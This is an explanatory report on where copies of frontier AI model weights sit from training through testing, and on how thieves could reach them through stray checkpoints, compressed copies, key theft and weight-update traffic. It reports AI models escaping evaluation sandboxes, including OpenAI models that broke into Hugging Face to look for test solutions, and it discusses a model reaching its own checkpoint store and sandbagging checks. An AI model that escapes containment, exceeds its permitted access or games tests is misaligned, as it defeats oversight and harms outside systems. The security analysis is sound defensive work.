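# Where copies of a frontier AI model's weights are kept, from training to retirement

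## What counts as a copy of a model's weights, and why does its location matter?

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Before training begins, engineers settle the model's architecture, which specifies what numbers a computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. Training then adjusts the weights over weeks or months of computation until the model produces useful text, code or images. Once training ends, the weights stop changing. A developer can save them as files, load the files onto other machines with suitable chips, and run the same model there.

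A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the weights of their frontier models to themselves. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they do not get the weights. A chip can only run the model with the weights in its memory, so a developer with many users has to copy them onto many machines, often ones that belong to someone else. How hard the model is to steal depends on where those copies are and who can access them.

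### What a thief gets from one copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of the problem, by the research organisation RAND, starts from the fact that a frontier model's weights cost far more to make than to use. Making them takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and a good deal of research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using finished weights takes only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Developers struggle to keep the architecture secret because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

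A thief therefore needs only one complete copy of the weights, which they can duplicate at will. The developer still has its own files but cannot revoke the thief's copies.

A thief can also escape the developer's limits on use. Some of these limits are separate programs that run alongside the model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with a broader set of classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. Someone who stole the weight files would have the model without the classifiers. Other limits are trained into the weights themselves, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the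 weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

How often this has happened depends on whether leaks are counted along with thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and perhaps a second, citing press coverage of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These findings are compatible because weights can leak without a break-in. Both cover only incidents that have become public.

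Distillation imitates a model without copying its weights, so it does not add to the number of copies. An outsider puts many questions to a model and trains a new one on the answers. The new model has its own weights and reproduces some of the original's abilities, while the original files never move. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had distilled models including Claude, GPT and Gemini on an industrial scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). According to the blog, Anthropic expects in its risk report that weight theft will become more attractive as developers close off distillation and other ways of getting at a model's abilities.

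### How large a copy is

The size of the files follows from the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and the number of bits that store each one. For a model with one trillion parameters:

- at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB);
- at 8 bits (1 byte), 10¹² × 1 byte = 1 TB;
- at 4 bits (half a byte), 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 TB.

Each step down the list rounds every weight more coarsely, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Real compressed files are somewhat larger than the sizes listed because they also store scaling factors for the rounded numbers.

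Two terabytes fit on a single consumer drive. Sending them out over a network is slower. At one gigabit per second, the 16 trillion bits take about four and a half hours, and the 4-bit version takes a little over an hour. RAND says the size of frontier models helps defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Compression reduces that advantage, a concern that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) raises in its title.

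### What people mean by "copy"

The simplest kind of copy is a file, or more often a set of files, stored on a disk. It can stay there for years without any program opening it.

A copy in transit exists while the weights move, for example between data centres, or within a server from main memory to the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. The transfer may be brief, but an eavesdropper who records all of it has a lasting copy. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for disguising weights inside accelerators, describes an earlier attack called Hermes. The attacker watched the link between a server's processor and its accelerator, and rebuilt a neural network without loss from the traffic alone.

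Another copy is loaded into accelerator memory when the service starts and stays there until the service stops, because the chip reads the weights again for every piece of output. Jain and colleagues point out that the weights in this memory are unencrypted. This is true even on chips with confidential computing, a hardware protection that on current accelerators controls who may read the memory but does not encrypt its contents. Switching off the power erases the copy, but while the service runs, an attacker can return to the same weights in the same place as often as necessary.

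Few chips can hold an entire frontier model, so engineers split the weights into shards and put each on a different chip. One shard out of eight is not enough to run the model, but RAND lists it as an open question whether part of the weights would help an attacker.

When the key to an encrypted copy is stored elsewhere, both locations matter, because the files are unreadable without the key. The key is typically a few dozen bytes long, so it lacks the protection that the weights get from being terabytes in size. Many experts think that a side-channel attack, which reads secrets from stray signals such as power use or radio emissions, is too slow to steal a whole model, but RAND points out that it could steal the key. RAND's interviewees also described staff with emergency access to all the relevant keys, including some in legal or compliance departments who have little technical training.

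Last, a derived copy is a set of new weights made from the original ones, for example by compressing them, converting them for another type of chip, or fine-tuning them (training the finished model a little further for a particular purpose). A derived copy keeps most of the original's capability, but a search for exact duplicates would miss it because its bytes are different.

A small example shows how far the counts can diverge. Suppose a developer has one model and keeps the 16-bit weights on a storage server. A second server holds an encrypted backup of them, with the key in a separate system. A third holds an 8-bit version for serving customers. Two groups of eight accelerators answer requests, and each group has the 8-bit version spread across its chips at 125 gigabytes per chip. (A group like this, the smallest that together holds the weights and answers requests, is a serving unit.)

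| What someone might count | Result |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Complete copies of the original 16-bit weights | 2 |
| Stored sets of files | 3 |
| Complete copies that are usable without a separate key | 4 |
| Complete copies of any version, encrypted or not | 5 |
| Servers and chips that hold any of the weights | 19 |

All of these answers are correct. An engineer who manages storage would say three, and a technician who must wipe every device would say 19. A statement that a company "has five copies" means little unless the company also says what it counted as a copy.

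From here on, "copy" on its own means a complete copy, which is a set of files or memory contents, on one or more machines, from which someone can recover all the weights of a version of the model. The example has five copies by this rule. An encrypted backup counts, with a note of where its key is kept, because an attacker who gets both can recover all the weights. The weights of a derived version count as a copy of that version. A single shard does not count, and a transfer adds a copy only when the full set has arrived somewhere, including on an eavesdropper's disk. The rule is a little crude because it ignores seven shards out of eight, which a developer would still not want a stranger to have.

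### Where copies sit, and how well protected they are

RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training; research on finished models, such as fine-tuning; internal deployment, for the developer's own use; public API deployment, where outside customers reach the model over the internet; and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 is meant for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, though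 RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system would thwart most of them.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Since then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has proposed a design for facilities that would meet it. The leading companies appear to be well below that level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of December 2026 that places both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but there is little dispute that the companies are well below SL5. Anthropic's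 own August report says that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

A security level describes a system, and one model's weights are usually stored on many systems at once. The same two terabytes of weights might have SL3 protection in one data centre and barely SL1 on a researcher's workstation. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's report, one trend making weights harder to protect is that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is unevenly mature.

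### The copy that nobody is guarding

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer to get at its weights. One of them, "additional (less secure) copies", lets the attacker avoid the main defences. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups and the local copies that research teams work with, but the security team may not know about them or may never have put much effort into protecting them. Others are accidental, such as checkpoints (saved states of a training run) left behind after training, or temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. It is possible that no one at the company knows these copies exist.

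Spending more to protect the main copy doesn't secure the others. An attacker who finds an old checkpoint on a poorly protected server can avoid the guards, hardware keys and access logs around the production system. RAND makes the same point about the attacks it catalogues. Different kinds of attack can provide independent paths to the weights, so strong defences against one don't make up for weak defences against another. RAND therefore recommends that developers monitor their copies from SL2 upwards and gather them onto a limited number of controlled systems.

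RAND's examples come from ordinary data breaches. In one, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of records on a laptop, and someone stole it. The records gave personal details of 17.5 million people who were serving in the armed forces or had done so in the past. The security of the department's central systems, however good, could not protect those copies.

The comparison is limited because RAND offers no case under this heading in which model weights escaped, and a two-terabyte model is harder to overlook on a laptop than a table of names. But a half-terabyte compressed version would fit on many laptops, and the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects developers to scale this back until the weights stay inside data centres.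 RAND makes a strong argument about how organisations lose track of data, but does not estimate how many stray copies of frontier models exist.

Additional copies do not all add the same risk. If the two serving units in the example above share administrators, keys and a network boundary, they belong to one security domain. A breach that reaches one will probably reach the other, so a third unit in the same domain may add little risk. A single backup in another company's storage, under different passwords, can add much more. Besides the number of copies, then, a developer needs to know each copy's security domain and its custodian, meaning the organisation that operates the machines.

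Location matters for verifying international agreements as well as for preventing theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Monitoring what a model is used for works only if it covers every running instance. One approach is to keep the weights in only a few places, such as the data centre where the model was trained, because a copy anywhere else could run unobserved. This requires very strong security around the weights, and another party must be able to verify that security.

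All this assumes that the weights are secret. RAND notes that once a developer has published them for anyone to download, there is no longer any value in securing specific copies. Knowing which of the developer's servers hold the weights then doesn't help establish who can run the model. Location still matters for a private version built on published weights, such as one that a company has fine-tuned on confidential data, because its new weights are secret.

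## How many copies does training create?

Training puts copies of the weights in chip memory and on disk. During a run, the chips adjusting the weights hold them in memory, often as many complete copies at once, and these are lost when the run stops. The run also periodically saves its state to disk, and those files last until someone deletes them. A large run can have more than a hundred complete copies in memory and a similar number in storage.

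Most of the public detail about training comes from companies that release their weights for anyone to download, such as Meta in the US and Moonshot AI in China. These companies have less reason to limit copies during training, because they plan to publish the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train. The figures here therefore show what training at this scale involves, but closed developers may do some of it differently.

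### Spreading the weights across a cluster

A run normally starts with initialisation, when software sets the model's weights to random numbers. A copy made at this point is worthless to a thief, but copies made later in training are more valuable. Some runs start from an existing model instead. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because Moonshot had already published that model, only what Cursor's own training added was secret.

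The software then spreads the weights over the cluster's GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. It can do this in several ways, and they affect the number of copies differently:

- Tensor parallelism cuts each layer of the model into pieces and gives every chip one piece.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips.
- Data parallelism sets up several groups of chips, each with the whole model, and feeds each group different training text. After every step the groups combine their results, so they all end up with the same weights.

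Tensor and pipeline parallelism divide one copy among more chips, so they add no copies. Data parallelism adds one for every group.

Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is an old model by now, but few developers have described a training run in such detail. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used 16,384 GPUs for much of the run, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 16-way pipeline parallelism. The count follows directly:

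- 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs hold one complete copy between them;
- 16,384 ÷ 128 = 128 groups, and so 128 complete copies.

At 2 bytes per weight, one copy takes up 810 gigabytes (GB). It is split across 128 GPUs, in 16 servers of eight, so each GPU holds about 6.3 GB. When Meta ran the job on 8,192 GPUs, there were 64 copies.

Training again used 128 copies of the weights during the stage that taught the model to handle long documents. Meta's configuration lists only eight data-parallel groups for this stage, but Meta had also begun to split each document across 16 sets of chips. Every set needs the same weights, so the number of copies was 8 × 16.

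Sharded data parallelism saves memory by removing some of the duplicate copies. In its fullest form, called ZeRO-3, each chip permanently stores only a small slice of the weights. It fetches the rest from other groups shortly before using them, then discards them. The cluster then holds one complete copy, plus the layers that chips have temporarily fetched. With this method, Meta could have reduced its 128 copies to about one.

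For Llama 3, Meta used a milder form than ZeRO-3, dividing up the other data held during training but leaving each group with a full copy of the weights to compute with. The extra copies made training faster. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that the model already fitted into memory, while ZeRO-3 would have added network traffic at every pipeline stage and slowed down other traffic.

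These copies probably didn't add much risk of theft, because all the GPUs were in one data centre building, on one network, and so probably in a single security domain. ZeRO-3 protects the weights less than the number of copies suggests, even against an attacker who controls only 16 servers. If those servers make up one group, all the weights still pass through them during a training step, and the attacker can record the weights.

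Moonshot's cluster had a similar structure. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the training of a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Most of them are in sub-networks called experts, which the software also divides among chips. A group of 256 GPUs, or 32 servers, holds one copy. The weights and the working space for updating them take up about 6 terabytes of memory across the group. Moonshot designed the software to run on any multiple of 32 servers, and each additional 32 hold another copy.

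### Saving the run to disk

Large clusters break down often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of them. The GPUs work in step, so a single GPU failure could force the whole job to restart. Newer clusters are larger. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, says that hardware in such facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly.

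The software regularly saves a checkpoint so that an interrupted run doesn't have to start over. A checkpoint that can resume training has to include more than the weights, because the optimizer, which calculates how to change each weight, uses a record of earlier steps. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is of recent gradients, which indicate how the weight should change, and the other is of their squares. Training software usually also keeps a 32-bit master version of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. For Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with a variant of Adam, the sizes would be roughly as follows.

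| Contents of a resumable checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| 16-bit weights (optional, since software can recreate them from the master) | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Total | 12 to 14 | 4.9 to 5.7 TB |

Two published figures fit this estimate. The *Distributed Training Tutorial*, an online guide, puts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model at about 112 GB before any working data. That is 16 bytes per parameter, 2 more than the estimate, because it includes the current gradients, which a checkpoint can leave out. Meta's report gives a range of 1 MB to 4 GB of saved state per GPU. The estimated 5.7 TB, divided evenly over 16,384 GPUs, is about 350 MB each, which falls within that range.

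A checkpoint's size per parameter depends on the optimizer. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, which keeps a single running average per parameter. If Moonshot stores that average at 32 bits, a checkpoint needs about 8 to 10 bytes per parameter.

A resumable checkpoint is six or seven times the size of the 16-bit weights, but its size does little to protect it from theft. A thief who only wants to run the model can round the master weights to 16 bits on the developer's own machines and send out just that 810 GB copy. Taking the whole checkpoint would also let the thief continue training where the developer left off.

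Meta's figures also put a limit on the time between saves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If that holds for the 54 days, the run lost less than 130 hours, or under 19 minutes for each unexpected interruption. Each failure loses the work done since the last save, which on average is half the time between saves. So even if restarting took no time, the saves were at most about 37 minutes apart on average, which means at least about 2,100 checkpoints in 54 days.

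Meta had room to keep all 2,100 checkpoints. At 5.7 TB each, they come to about 12 petabytes, and the project's storage system had a capacity of 240 petabytes (240,000 TB). Writing one checkpoint takes about three seconds at the system's sustained speed of 2 TB per second. The training data also needed space, but Meta would not have had to delete old checkpoints for lack of disks. At a company with this much storage, the number of checkpoints kept depends mostly on company policy and how diligently staff delete old ones.

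### Which checkpoints survive

To recover from a failure, a training run needs only its latest checkpoint and perhaps a few earlier ones in case the latest is damaged. Developers commonly delete most of the others automatically, keeping one at longer intervals so they can go back if training goes wrong. They rarely publish their schedules for keeping checkpoints, but Meta, Moonshot and Cursor have reported several other uses for older ones.

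Researchers sometimes need the weights of an unfinished model for something other than restarting the run. Meta made the final pre-trained version of Llama 3 by averaging checkpoints from the last phase of the run, so it had to keep several of them until it could average them. Moonshot used an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 to compare ways of rewording training text. Cursor took a checkpoint from the middle of a training stage and trained additional layers on top of it, which let the finished model answer faster.

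Unfinished models vary a lot in value. A checkpoint from the first day of a long run is of little use to a thief, but one from the last week may be nearly as capable as the final model. Early and late checkpoints often sit in the same storage system, where the same people can read them.

### Replicas and backups

Storage systems also add copies. Because disks can fail, a system that holds valuable files keeps enough extra data to survive the loss of several disks. The simplest method is replication, which stores each file in full two or three times on different machines. Each replica is a complete copy, although a large one may be split into blocks across many disks.

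Erasure coding splits a file into, say, ten fragments and calculates four more from them, so that any ten of the fourteen are enough to rebuild the file. The fragments take up 1.4 times the space of the original, compared with three times for triple replication. By the rule in the previous section, they count as one complete copy, because rebuilding the weights takes ten fragments and only four would be left over.

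Splitting the file this way protects it if someone steals a disk, but not if someone steals a password, because the storage system reassembles the file for anyone with permission to read it. Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage, the usual choice for bulk data and backups in AI data centres, as having two basic operations, one to put an object in and one to get it out. An intruder who can use the second operation receives the whole checkpoint.

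A backup at another site multiplies the total again. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer keeps 20 checkpoints of 5 TB each:

| Storage arrangement | Complete copies | Space used |
|---|---|---|
| One site, erasure coding (10 + 4 fragments) | 20 | 140 TB |
| One site, three replicas | 60 | 300 TB |
| Two sites, erasure coding at each | 40 | 280 TB |
| Two sites, three replicas at each | 120 | 600 TB |

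The last row's total is 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 copies, or six copies of each of 20 different versions of the model. Even 120 copies would fill only 0.25% of the storage Meta had for Llama 3, so cost is unlikely to limit the number.

For security, the second site probably matters more than the replicas, because it may be a separate security domain.

At the end of training, the developer exports the weights by writing them to a new set of files, without the optimizer's data and in a layout that other software can load and run. These files are smaller than a checkpoint and go on to testing and to customers. The developer usually keeps the checkpoint they came from.

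### Reinforcement learning

After training a model on text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a scoring system rates the attempts. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. The model generates these attempts in the same way it answers customers, so this stage also needs serving units with complete copies of the weights. Each time the trainer changes the weights, it has to send new copies to those units.

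Reinforcement learning can use many more GPUs for generating than for training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve reinforcement learning jobs with a configured capacity of up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating. Those 8,576 GPUs would hold 268 copies if each copy took 32 GPUs, or 1,072 if each took eight. These totals are illustrations, since the number of GPUs per copy is an assumption.

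In the Kimi K2 run, the trainer and the generators took turns on the same machines. While the generators used the GPUs, the trainer's weights waited in the servers' ordinary memory, so a server could contain parts of two complete copies at once. Moonshot found that sending the updates through shared file storage was impractical, because thousands of chips would all be reading at the same time. It built a program called a checkpoint engine, which runs on the training servers and works through the model one piece at a time:

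1. Each server's engine collects the weights that its local trainer holds.
2. The engines broadcast these to each other, so the full set passes through all of them.
3. Each generating chip takes the shard it needs from the engine next to it.

Broadcasting moves several times more data than necessary, as Moonshot acknowledges, but it kept the software simple. It also has a security drawback, because anyone who controls a single server can record the entire model as it arrives.

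*Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids this. It works out in advance which slice of the weights each generating chip will keep, and the chip fetches only that slice from the trainer. The method is meant to save time and memory, but it also means that a compromised generating server has access to only its own part of the model. In the largest test, 32 training servers sent Kimi K2 to 16 generating servers. Each group of four generating servers held a complete copy, so every update replaced four copies, or 7.9 TB of data. The trainer held at least one more copy.

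| Source | Model | Machines | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | Trainer and generators on the same GPUs | Under 30 seconds |
| Moonshot's notes on its released software, *checkpoint engine* | Kimi K2 | Thousands of GPUs | About 20 seconds |
| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 256 training GPUs, 128 generating GPUs | 7.5 seconds |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, 235 billion parameters | 16 training GPUs, 16 generating GPUs | 3.5 seconds |

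The setups differ too much to compare their speeds directly. However, Hao and colleagues also timed an ordinary broadcast of the Qwen model on the same machines, which took 65 seconds.

These times show that copying a trillion-parameter model has become routine. A training cluster sends out terabytes of weights in seconds after every update. A security team that watches for unusually large transfers can't raise an alarm each time, so it has to know which machines are supposed to receive the weights. The set of machines may change during the run. In the system that Hao and colleagues built, a generating server that fails and comes back receives the current weights automatically at the next update.

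Repeatedly sending out new weights doesn't increase the number of copies in memory over time, because each new version overwrites the last. Several versions may exist at once for a while, since many systems let the generators keep using slightly old weights while the trainer produces newer ones.

The generators may also use a compressed version. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses, ran reinforcement learning on Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 16-bit weights in the trainer and mostly 4-bit weights in the generators. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the full version is 5.6 TB and the compressed one is somewhat more than a quarter of that. Applied Compute found that the generators' outputs differed from the trainer's by about as much with compression as without it. This gives developers with secret weights a reason to use compressed copies during training, even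 though their smaller size makes them the easiest to steal.

Another technique, called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for running models, used it on Kimi K3 and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 43% to 77% in 12 hours. After each step, the trainer only has to send out the add-on, which is useless without the original weights. Every generating machine still needs access to the original weights, but they don't have to be sent again.

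### Training at more than one site

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in one building. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning within a single cluster, where a small group of servers trains the model and a larger group generates outputs. Other developers spread the work over several sites, usually because no single site has enough free chips.

Every site that generates attempts needs at least one complete copy. A site that shares in the training could hold only some of the layers, but this would be slow because the chips in a pipeline constantly wait for each other's results. Meta arranged its cluster so that data-parallel groups communicated over the longest network paths, because their communication tolerates delay best. A developer who splits a run between cities has the same reason to put whole groups at each site, which gives each site complete copies. Each site is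 also likely to have its own checkpoint store so that it can restart quickly.

Cursor has described such a setup for Composer 2, though companies that keep their weights private rarely publish such accounts. The job used GPUs in three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the attempts on clusters in the US and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the new weights to a shared folder in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, and each generating cluster downloaded them from there.

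Sending two terabytes of weights across an ocean at every step would be too slow, so Cursor sent only the changes. Each training machine kept a copy of the weights it had last uploaded, compared it with the new weights and sent the compressed difference. A step of reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so the difference for the whole trillion-parameter model came to a few gigabytes. The receiving clusters applied it to the version they already had.

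At a minimum, complete copies existed in the training cluster and in generating clusters on two continents. The cloud folder added another exposure, because anyone who had the starting weights and could read the folder's chain of updates could rebuild each later version. A large model's size normally helps protect it from theft, but the updates are small enough that a thief who had stolen the weights once could keep them current by copying a few gigabytes per step. Each transfer would take under a minute on an ordinary office connection and be hard to pick out from other traffic.

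Cursor's method suits reinforcement learning, where the sites can work fairly independently. It doesn't show how a developer would divide the first and largest stage of training, in which all the chips have to synchronize after every step. The strictest security proposals may rule out splitting either stage across sites, since the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues confines each protected area for weights to a single facility.

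### Experiments, intermediate models and leftovers

The main run produces only some of a project's weights. Before it starts, researchers train smaller models to test their ideas, often in ablation runs, which change or remove one ingredient to see the effect. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters to decide how large Llama 3 should be. Moonshot tested its optimizer on a 53-billion-parameter model. These are separate models, and most are too weak to be worth stealing, though they can reveal something about the developer's methods.

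Intermediate versions of the full-size model are more valuable. Meta refined Llama 3 in six rounds after pre-training. It trained a reward model, which scores answers, then fine-tuned the main model on good examples, then trained it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. At each of these stages, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. If it did this in every round and averaged only two models each time, each round would produce six models and three averages, making 54 sets of weights over six rounds. These would take up about 44 TB at 16 bits per weight, and many would be close to the final model in ability. The actual number could well be higher, because averaging requires at least two models.

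Some developers train several specialist models and then combine them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares a merged "student" model with separate teacher models, including one for agentic tasks such as coding and one for alignment. On two of the coding tests, the agentic teacher scored 43.4 (DeepSWE) and 80.6 (SWE-bench Verified), and the student scored 40.2 and 81.1. A thief who wanted a coding model would have done about as well with the teacher, but a developer might regard the teacher as an intermediate product and protect it less carefully.

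Converting the weights creates more copies. Training and serving software store weights in different layouts, so engineers save a version in the serving layout, and often a compressed one too. If a conversion fails or the result performs badly, they try again with other settings, and the earlier attempts can stay on the disk. Engineers also load checkpoints onto other machines to investigate faults or measure progress. Cursor, for instance, moved GPUs to a temporary deployment for each training step it wanted to evaluate, and sent the weights there from another region.

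Leftover copies can accumulate even when everyone is careful, because each file is made for a purpose but often remains after that purpose has ended. RAND warned about these copies, and training produces more full-size versions of a model than any later stage.

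## Where do copies go for testing, inside and outside the company?

Before releasing a model, developers test it on large sets of tasks, many of which involve writing software, operating a computer or attacking a practice network. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can affect. The sandbox typically contains only the files and tools for the task, while the weights are on a separate inference server, the machine or group of machines that runs the model.

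A test typically runs like this:

1. A control program, called a harness, sends the task to the inference server as text.
2. The server runs the model and sends back its reply, which may include a command, such as one to open a file.
3. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, which executes it and returns the output.
4. The harness sends that output to the server, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time.
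5. A grading program scores the result.

The weights stay on the server, so hundreds of sandboxes can share one complete copy, and wiping a sandbox doesn't remove any copy. But a researcher with a small model may run everything on one machine, and if the task is to train another model, the sandbox will contain that model's weights.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires this separation. Every system that needs direct access to the weights, including inference servers, must be inside protected areas called weight enclaves. Research experiments carried out by an AI model run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

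Two sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in the test infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. In August, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular had let one of Meta's models attack an outside service.

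A model can do all this without its weights moving, because the inference server generates the commands and the sandbox executes them. To copy its own weights, the model would need a route to the machines that store them. The OpenAI incident is more worrying in this respect, because the models combined vulnerabilities in OpenAI's own systems with others at Hugging Face. If the sandbox and the checkpoint store share an internal network, a model that escapes the sandbox could reach the store.

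OpenAI then isolated its systems more strictly, encrypted the model's checkpoints and restricted access to them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company also paused any workload that did not yet comply with these controls, which suggests that some copies had been in use under weaker rules.

### Extra versions for internal tests

Some tests need more than a model's text output, so they have to run on the machines that hold its weights. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They may also change the activations to see how the model's behaviour responds, which is known as steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports both. Neither changes the weights, but both require researchers to run their own code on these machines. The draft SL5 standard would allow only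 tested and signed code there, which could slow down researchers who write new experiments every day.

Other tests do produce new weights. Developers often make a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal could hide what the model can do. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5 when it checked for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests, and one of Mythos 5.1 to evaluate that model's ability to run influence campaigns. Testers also fine-tune models on dangerous material to find out what an attacker could achieve by doing the same.

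| What the tester changes | New set of weights? |
|---|---|
| Instructions given to the model | No |
| Classifiers that block requests, switched off | No |
| Activations, read or altered while the model runs | No |
| Stage of training, by loading an earlier checkpoint | No, but the developer has to keep that version |
| Refusals, removed by training | Yes |
| Abilities or behaviour, altered by fine-tuning | Yes, or an add-on to the original weights |

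Fine-tuning can quickly increase the number of versions. Suppose a team starts with the final and helpful-only versions of a two-terabyte model and fine-tunes each on five datasets with three settings. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 derived copies, or 60 TB. If the team trains LoRA add-ons instead, it needs only the two original versions, which take up 4 TB, and 30 much smaller files.

A helpful-only version is the worst of these to lose, because a thief could use it for harmful purposes straight away. The difference may be small, though, since someone with the ordinary weights could train the refusals out. A developer would have good reason to protect both equally well, even though only the ordinary version is a product.

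### Four ways to let outsiders test a model

Companies also rely on outside testers, who may find problems that staff missed and who have less reason to play them down. The weights are kept in different places during the test, depending on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Copies it adds |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Developer's inference servers | Usually none, perhaps an extra serving unit |
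| Deeper access on the developer's machines | Developer's inference or research servers | Any variants made for the tests |
| Supervised reading room | Machines in the room, or the developer's servers connected to it | One or more if the machines are in the room |
| Transfer | Tester's own machines | At least one, plus the tester's backups and variants |

API access is the most familiar arrangement, and it can give testers much more than an ordinary customer gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. They can also be given helpful-only versions, checkpoints from training, the model's raw written reasoning and the option to switch off classifiers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as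 the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access covers all the activations and the gradients used in training.

A tester who fine-tunes a model through an API creates a derived copy on the developer's servers. The tester can use this copy but never receives the weights file. After the test, the developer has an additional version to delete.

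Information can still leak through an API. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used the probabilities a model returned to work out details of its size and architecture. Testers, or anyone who stole their passwords, could also distil the model by training another one on its outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risk of model theft as medium for ordinary queries and high for read access to the model's internals. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the theft, which would be much harder without it.

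These ratings come from a British security think tank that ran workshops and consulted 39 experts, with support from Google. The think tank calls them indicative. It also rates types of access without separating them by location. Reading weights from a file on the tester's own disk and studying activations through an interface that never releases the weights both count as read access to internals, though they are very different.

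Testers with deeper access can run white-box experiments on the developer's machines, either remotely through a restricted interface or on site. The interface itself needs limits, since research cited by Charnock and colleagues suggests that someone with enough activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of a model, or possibly its weights.

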